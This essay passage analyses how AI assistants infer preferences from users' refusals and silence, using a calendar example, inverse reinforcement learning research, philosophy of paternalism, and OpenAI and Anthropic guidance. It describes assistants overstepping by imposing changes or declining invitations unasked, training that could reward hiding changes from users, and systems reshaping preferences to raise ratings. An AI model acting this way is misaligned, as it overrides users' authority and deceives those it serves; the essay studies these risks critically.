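Suppose there is a 30% chance that a user dislikes a change. Users who dislike it refuse it 90% of the time, whether the assistant offers or imposes it. Users who like it refuse it 10% of the time when the assistant offers it and 50% of the time when the assistant imposes it. Out of 100 users, we would expect these refusals:

| | Offered | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
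| Refusals by the 30 who dislike the change | 27 | 27 |
| Refusals by the 70 who like the change | 7 | 35 |
| All refusals | 34 | 62 |
| Share of refusals from users who dislike it | 79% | 44% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for an imposed change:

P(dislikes it, given a refusal) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

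After a user refuses an imposed change, the assistant should therefore raise its estimate that she dislikes it from 30% to 44%. A learner that treats the refusal as a declined offer would raise it to 79% and probably drop the change, even though more than half of the users who refused it like it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an even cruder method, which treats any human intervention as a penalty for what the system had just been doing.

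More data of the same kind makes the mistake worse. If the user refuses three similar imposed changes, and each refusal counts as separate evidence, the correct estimate is 71%, while the learner that ignores the mode reaches 99.7%. Even 71% would be too high if the same resentment caused all three refusals, because the later ones would add little information.

The size of the error depends on these refusal rates, which nobody appears to have measured for AI assistants. If users who like the change refused it only 15% of the time when the assistant imposed it, the correct estimate after one refusal would be 72%, and ignoring how the change was made would cause a much smaller error.

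Inverse reinforcement learning can work well despite some false assumptions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that a learner using the formula above tolerates any error in β, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often people slip up. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out exactly which errors such learners tolerate. But resentment doesn't average out as random slips do, because it pushes people towards refusing imposed changes.

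A very wide class of models tolerates no error, however small, in its assumptions about what people's actions lead to. An assistant could make such an error by assuming that moving a meeting back to its original time affects only that meeting, when the office worker who moved it also expects this to discourage the next unrequested change.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows a more basic problem. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she turns that into action, so any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how she decides. The office worker might want her old week and pursue it sensibly, or want the new week but resent having it imposed. She might even want the new week and always do the opposite of what she wants. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't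 help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.

This is true even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so the developer has to add an assumption, such as that her answer to an offer is a better guide to what she wants than her response to an imposition. That seems reasonable, since people judge what others want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people already share assumptions of this kind.

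A developer could also assume that people act in order to be understood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it to go at the side or on top. A robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone learns little when she puts a block at the side. If it initially gave her shape a 25% chance, its estimate can rise to at most 40%, and it finishes the wrong shape whatever she does.

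A robot can do better if it assumes she chose her move to be clear. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put the block on top, which fits only that shape, so a block at the side shows which shape she wants. Similarly, a user who disliked only the new Thursday slot would have moved only that meeting. If she moves everything back, including meetings that clearly suited her, she may be telling the assistant to ask first. The assistant can infer this only if its developer included wanting to be asked among the possibilities it considers.

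Some researchers doubt that machines should interpret behaviour in this way, because people may not be trying to teach them. The office worker, for example, may have pressed "undo all" because it was quicker. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that such a robot reacts more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result whether or not they mean to teach it. They have tested the method only on the block-building task.

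### Silence that looks like approval

A learner can also make the opposite error by treating a lack of objections as approval. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) train robots while a person watches and takes over when she thinks it necessary. When she doesn't take over, their method infers that the robot's actions were "already good enough". This extra evidence is useful, and in four simulated tasks the method equalled or beat every alternative they tried.

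Other systems interpret inaction according to what happens by default. Silence counts against a suggestion because an ignored suggestion disappears, but it counts in favour of an imposed change because the change stays in place. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a language model to classify users' replies, and its instructions list moving on to the next stage as positive feedback.

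But people may also be silent because they haven't noticed the change, or because they tried to reverse it and gave up. Suppose that only half of the 100 users in the example notice an imposed change. Then 69 won't refuse it, and 24% of those 69 dislike it, not far below the 30% the assistant started with. A learner that assumes everyone noticed would estimate that only 8% of those 69 dislike it.

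Training an assistant to avoid refusals would therefore reward concealment. If the assistant announces the imposed change, everyone notices and 62% refuse, but if it doesn't, half notice and 31% refuse. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever leads to fewer refusals. It could also reinforce making changes in small steps, or in settings people rarely open.

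Korkmaz and Bıyık partly allow for misleading silence by including the effort of taking over:

P(takes over) = Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The function Φ converts a number into a probability (0 becomes 50%), and c is the effort. When c is high, people may put up with actions they dislike. The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot will do, so someone who doesn't expect a mistake is unlikely to prevent one.

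In their model c is fixed, but a developer could lower it for changes that people resent. Suppose the office worker values the new week at 2 more than the old one, and the effort of moving her meetings back counts as 1 against doing so. The formula gives Φ(−3), or about a 0.1% chance that she moves them. If resentment makes taking back control worth an extra 3 to her, the chance is Φ(0), or 50%. If she did move them, the model without the resentment term would imply that she dislikes the new week, because it gives almost no chance that someone who likes the new week would move them.

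### When the system changes what people want

People who stop objecting may also have stopped minding. Their silence then does show approval, but the assistant helped to produce that approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by letting a person's reward function change in response to an AI system's actions.

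In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third. Over a long enough period, the system scores highest by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

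Imposed calendar changes could follow the same pattern with less at stake. Suppose the office worker rates the first imposed week at −1 and, once she is used to the assistant arranging her calendar, each later week at +2. The total is positive from the second week on. Her ratings would be the same whether the assistant had convinced her that the changes were good or she had just grown tired of objecting.

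Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. One rule uses the person's final preferences, which resembles training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers. This rule permits any influence that she approves of afterwards. Another uses her initial preferences, but this can stop her from changing her mind for good reasons.

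Their most cautious rule permits only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. It would rule out imposing weeks on the office worker, because she objects now, and allow an offer that she would welcome both now and later. But Harari and Amir found that offers can bother people too, so the rule might forbid even those. In Bob's case, the rule permits the system only to do nothing.

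Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. A calendar assistant that plans only a day ahead gains nothing from wearing down the office worker's objections over several weeks, but it also ignores any trust it loses. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this loss of trust with clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people doubt later recommendations.

The example of Bob is invented, and the conflict between his earlier and later preferences depends on the numbers chosen for it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem good when the same numbers are given a different story, such as one about someone who dislikes delegating at first and is later glad she learned to do it. Their model scores what happens to a person under each set of preferences, but it can't directly represent a wish not to have those preferences changed. They suggest adding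 such wishes to the model.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the most cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should set limits on that influence. Their model separates what a system does from how it interacts with the person, including how it presents options and asks for her input. This is close to the distinction between an outcome and the mode of change.

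The system then tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints, called meta-preferences. One limits how far and how fast the system may change her preferences compared with a baseline, which in some settings would be minimal intervention. Another requires it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The others concern conflict among her goals, whether she would endorse the result later, and whether the system makes her factual beliefs less accurate.

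The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow. If they allow very little, their system could be almost as inactive as the one they criticise.

Limiting changes in preferences also doesn't address the office worker's complaint. She liked the new week from the start, so an assistant could impose good weeks on her for years without changing her preferences. Asking her later whether she endorses the result doesn't help either if she has become used to it by then. Their model could represent her complaint, but only if its measure of well-being counts not being asked as a harm.

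### Making refusals easier to interpret

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by randomly choosing which users an assistant asks about a change before making it. If 34% of the users it asked and 62% of the others refused the change, as in the example, about 50 users in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about 4,000 in each.

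Such an experiment imposes changes on people, so a responsible developer would limit it to minor ones that are easy to undo. Results for the colours of calendar labels may not hold for meetings, which matter more to people.

With data of this kind, a developer could give the model the mode, imposed or offered, as an input, because people's dislike of not being asked cancels out when changes made in the same mode are compared. The learner could then assume that people refuse 50% of the changes they like when those changes are imposed and 10% when they are offered. The assistant would have to record whether it asked and, if possible, whether the user saw the change.

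A reversible trial makes silence less misleading. The assistant could offer the office worker the new schedule for two weeks, after which her calendar would revert unless she chose to keep the change. If she did nothing, the change would end, so the assistant wouldn't mistake an oversight for approval. She would also have tried the schedule before deciding whether to keep it.

However, trying a change can alter what people think of it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. If the assistant starts the trial without asking, the trial is itself an imposition.

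### Deciding whether to ask

The assistant can avoid imposing a change by asking first, but asking has a cost. Suppose a change is worth 10 to a user if she accepts it, and she loses 15 if the assistant imposes it and she resents it. Asking costs her 1 because it interrupts her, and if she says no, nothing else happens. The chance that she accepts is 0.8 if the assistant asks and 0.6 if it imposes the change. The average values are:

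Asking: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Imposing: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

The assistant should ask. But if it wrongly estimates the chance of acceptance after an imposition at 0.95, it will value imposing at:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 8.75

This is more than 7, so the assistant acts without asking. It could arrive at 0.95 by treating silence as approval. If it imposes the change on 100 users and 40 resent it, but 35 of those 40 don't object, it will record 95 acceptances. Imposing the change on more users would produce similar records, so the assistant would have no reason to correct its estimate.

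With these penalties and benefits, imposing is better than asking only if more than 88% of users accept the imposed change. An assistant with accurate estimates could therefore make changes without asking when nearly everyone welcomes them. Offers may burden users beyond the interruption, but at the true acceptance rates, the penalty for asking would have to be 8 for imposing to be as good.

The assistant also learns more about whether a user likes a change if it asks first. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With the refusal rates in the earlier example, the user's answer to an offer provides about 0.46 bits about whether she likes the change, while her reaction to a change made without asking provides about 0.12. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing what kind of feedback to request based on how much information it is expected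 to provide, while taking account of burdens such as the time it takes people to give it.

A standing permission reduces the number of questions the assistant has to ask. The user might agree once to let the assistant move internal meetings by up to an hour. This could prevent much of the resentment, since the people in Kessler and Leider's experiment did not hold back when they had agreed to a minimum beforehand.

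Suppose the assistant asks once for permission to make 20 changes, which subtracts 0.05 from the value of each. It will then also make the 20% of changes that the user would have declined. If having to undo one of those subtracts 2, the average value per change is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.05 = 7.55, compared with 7 for asking every time. If it subtracts 5, the average falls to 6.95, and asking every time is slightly better.

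These figures are based on the assumption that she doesn't resent the changes she has authorised. She may have agreed on the first day without realising how often the assistant would act, and if she doesn't withdraw the permission later, she may be satisfied or may have forgotten about it. The assistant could let permissions expire after a few months and show her a list of the changes it has made when it asks her to renew one.

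## Whether resistance should count as part of what people value

Even a perfect forecast that the office worker will resent her new calendar doesn't settle whether the assistant should go ahead, because an act can be right despite resistance or wrong without it. A doctor can be right to give a child an injection he knows will make her cry, and a stranger does wrong by reading someone's diary even if he knows she will never find out.

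Philosophers and economists disagree about whether, and why, it matters that a person resents a beneficial change made without asking her. Some treat her resentment as a passing emotion that would not be part of her considered preferences. Others think being asked is valuable in itself, so not being asked is a real loss, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Still others think she has authority over her own affairs, so acting without asking wrongs her even when it helps and she doesn't mind.

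Two cases show the differences. In one, the assistant moves a user's meetings without asking, and she resents it for a day before deciding she is glad. In the other, the assistant declines an invitation before she sees it. She would have declined it herself, she gains a free hour, and she never finds out.

### What she would want with a clear head

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, defended a version of the first view in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He thought morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible on average. But he counted only a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for making rational choices. If she reaches for a glass of water without knowing it is contaminated, handing it to her does not satisfy her true preferences.

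People make poor choices when they are angry. On this view, the assistant should serve the judgement the office worker reaches once she has calmed down, so moving the meetings was right. Her day of annoyance counts only as a small unpleasantness, like a headache. Declining the invitation was also right, because she would have declined it herself.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a related test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2018 article, Sunstein says the test works well when people already know what they want, as drivers using satellite navigation do, or when they want help with self-control. It works less well when people would be content with several outcomes, or when the nudge itself shapes their later preferences. If the office worker would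 have come to like any tidy calendar within a month, her approval doesn't show that the assistant picked the right one.

Harsanyi's view supports ignoring her resentment only if she would drop it on reflection. She might drop it if she was angry because she thought the assistant had cancelled a meeting, when it had only moved it. But she could also know every fact, be calm and still want to be asked. In the German surveys, aversion to enforced Covid measures was about as strong after two years as at the start, which a passing mood can't easily explain.

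Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, including resentment, sadism, envy and malice. But he meant hostility towards other people, and a wish to run one's own calendar harms nobody. If a person would still have that wish after reflection, Harsanyi's theory has to count it.

### Being asked as something of value

Frey and colleagues, in their work on procedural utility, and Bartling and colleagues, in theirs on the price people put on keeping a decision, both treat having a say as valuable apart from the result. Philosophers often trace a similar idea to John Stuart Mill. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle that self-protection is the only ground for interfering with anyone's liberty. Dworkin finds two arguments for this principle in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which Dworkin thinks is too weak to support a nearly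 absolute ban on it. The other is that free choice is itself valuable. He argues that even this allows exceptions, since preventing one choice can protect many later ones, as when Mill refuses to let people sell themselves into slavery.

So someone who values choice can weigh its loss against a benefit. The result depends on whether a loss she never feels still counts. Frey and colleagues describe procedural utility as pleasure or displeasure, which suggests that an unnoticed decision doesn't reduce it. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, however, the philosopher R. M. Hare argues that frustrating someone's desire is against her interest even if she never learns of it. He writes that people who secretly cheat him harm him because he very much wants not to be cheated. By the same reasoning, if the office worker wants to answer her own invitations, the assistant acted against her interest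 by answering one for her.

Suppose each change benefits her by 5, a day of annoyance subtracts 3, and an unmet wish to be asked subtracts 4. If only feelings count, the moved meetings are worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her and the declined invitation is worth 5. If the wish counts as well, the meetings are worth −2 and the invitation is worth 1.

If only feelings count, the assistant would do better by her by also hiding the moved meetings, since that would spare her the day of annoyance. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to agree with Hare, or to give up weighing altogether.

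### Authority over one's own affairs

In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), the philosopher of law Seana Shiffrin argues that someone acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they consider their own judgement better. She considers this disrespectful whether or not it turns out well, so weighing is not her basic test. An act can be paternalistic even if it involves no force and the other person does not object or know about it.

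Both of the assistant's actions seem to fit. A developer who programs an assistant to overrule users whenever it predicts a better result has decided for them whose judgement is better, so the assistant's actions can insult users even if the software itself holds no opinion on the matter.

On Shiffrin's account, whether an act is paternalistic depends partly on its motive. Her essay defends a legal doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call the doctrine paternalistic because they think it protects people from their own bad bargains. Shiffrin answers that a court may be unwilling to help one party exploit another. Similarly, an assistant that moves a meeting because the room has flooded is not putting its judgement about what is good for the office worker above her own, though it may still owe her a message.

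Other definitions treat the unnoticed case differently. *Paternalism* (Suber, 1999) defines paternalism as acting for another person's good without her consent, which covers both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that the person would prefer not to be treated this way. The moved meetings meet that condition, but the declined invitation meets it only if she would have minded had she known. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he in fact died horribly. She may be comforted and never complain, but her silence doesn't show that she would have wanted the lie.

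In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) separates two liberal objections to paternalism: that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run, and that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. He also describes soft paternalism, the doctrine that people may be protected only from choices that were not substantially voluntary. Even soft paternalists would have trouble defending the assistant, since the office worker arranged her old week freely and knowingly.

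The obvious objection to the authority view is that it forbids too much. Few people feel wronged when a friend straightens a picture on their wall. Defenders of the view can reply that friends have a general understanding that amounts to permission, but then someone has to decide what that understanding covers. Defenders also have to say who has authority over what. For example, a meeting is on several people's calendars, and the office worker has no more right than her colleagues to set its time alone.

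| What counts | Resented for a day, then endorsed | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Considered preferences, if these leave out being asked | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Being asked, but only as she feels it | Acceptable if the benefit exceeds the annoyance | Acceptable |
| Being asked, felt or not | Acceptable if the benefit exceeds the annoyance and the unmet wish | Acceptable if the benefit exceeds the unmet wish |
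| Her authority | Wrong | Wrong |

### Whether later approval justifies the change

The moved meetings seem easier to defend than the authority view implies, because the office worker ends up endorsing them. Dworkin makes a well-known argument of this kind about parents, who restrict a child on the bet that the child will later recognise the restriction as wise. He calls this future-oriented consent. There is some case for extending the argument to adults, since by the second day the office worker has lived with the new week and knows more about it than she did when she objected.

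One objection is that an intervention can cause people to approve of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a psychological process that converts two people, against their wishes, to each other's religious or philosophical beliefs. Both come to accept their new beliefs sincerely, but Rawls says we still may not do this to them. He allows paternalism only when someone's reason or will has evidently failed, and even then it must respect the person's settled aims. The new calendar respects the office worker's aims, but her reason had not failed.

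She may also endorse the new week without endorsing how she got it. If a neighbour borrows her car without permission and returns it with a full tank, she can be glad of the petrol, and even forgive him, and still think he should have asked. A developer who asks users "Are you happy with your calendar now?" will therefore learn little about whether they accept being overruled. It would be better to ask whether they want the assistant to do the same thing again without checking.

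Another problem is that the assistant acts before the person has approved the change, with only a prediction that they will. If later approval makes the act right, two assistants with the same evidence could do the same thing to two similar people, and one would have acted rightly and the other wrongly because of how each person felt afterwards. Defenders can say instead that a well-founded prediction of approval is enough, but then they are justifying the act by the prediction rather than by consent.

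Later approval can't justify the declined invitation, because the office worker never learns of it. A defender would have to appeal to what she would say if someone told her, which makes the justification hypothetical. For adults, Dworkin similarly asks what protections fully rational people would agree to in advance, much as people buy insurance against their own lapses. An assistant could usually get her actual agreement by asking beforehand which invitations it may decline.

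### What each view asks of a system

Someone who thinks only considered preferences matter needs to predict what the user would decide when calm and informed. Side-by-side comparisons cancel out the user's dislike of not being asked, which may be an advantage here if she really would dismiss that dislike on reflection. To check whether users would, a developer could tell them how a change came about and ask what they think of it a week or a month later. The assistant would still need to predict resistance, because the office worker gets no free morning if she moves everything back first.

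Someone who thinks being asked has value needs to predict how much people lose when they aren't asked, on the same scale as the benefit of the change. The calculation of when to ask assumes this number is already known. If losses count even when people don't feel them, the developer can't get the number from records of complaints and reversals, and would have to ask people in advance how much they care about deciding various things.

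On the authority view, the assistant needs a rule about permission. If a decision belongs to the user and she hasn't authorised this kind of change, the assistant must ask her or leave things alone, regardless of how she would react. It still has to interpret what she has authorised, and it can get that wrong.

A utilitarian could adopt the same rule for practical reasons. Hare thought that because people are bad at working out consequences case by case, they should usually follow good general principles. Harsanyi held that society does better when people respect a network of rights in all but extreme emergencies than when they override rights whenever it seems expedient. An assistant that forecasts resentment badly has a strong reason to follow such a rule.

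But better forecasts would weaken only one of the two justifications. If the rule exists because assistants misjudge people, a developer could relax it for an assistant that rarely does. On the authority view, better forecasts would be no reason to relax it, just as knowing a friend's tastes perfectly doesn't entitle anyone to order her dinner without asking.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

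On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. Another is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

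These values can conflict, because a model that looks past the literal request may start making decisions for the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

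That last instruction rules out acting on a forecast of considered judgement alone, however accurate it is. OpenAI instead has the model use such forecasts to help decide what to raise with the user. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should also check with people when it sees a new opportunity they might want. A better arrangement of the office worker's week is such an opportunity, so the assistant should show it to her before moving anything.

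In its current constitution for Claude, a document about the model's values and behaviour published in January 2026, Anthropic takes a position close to the authority view. It asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about matters within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude also should not actively do something other than what the user requested unless asked.

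In other passages, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh a person's welfare against her autonomy when she wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. Anthropic also treats dependence on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test much like Harsanyi's. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it herself.

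Both documents describe aims, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. If the office worker tells her assistant to move meetings without checking, she has given it permission. If the company that built the calendar app turns off the checking for her, the assistant has the developer's permission but may not have hers.
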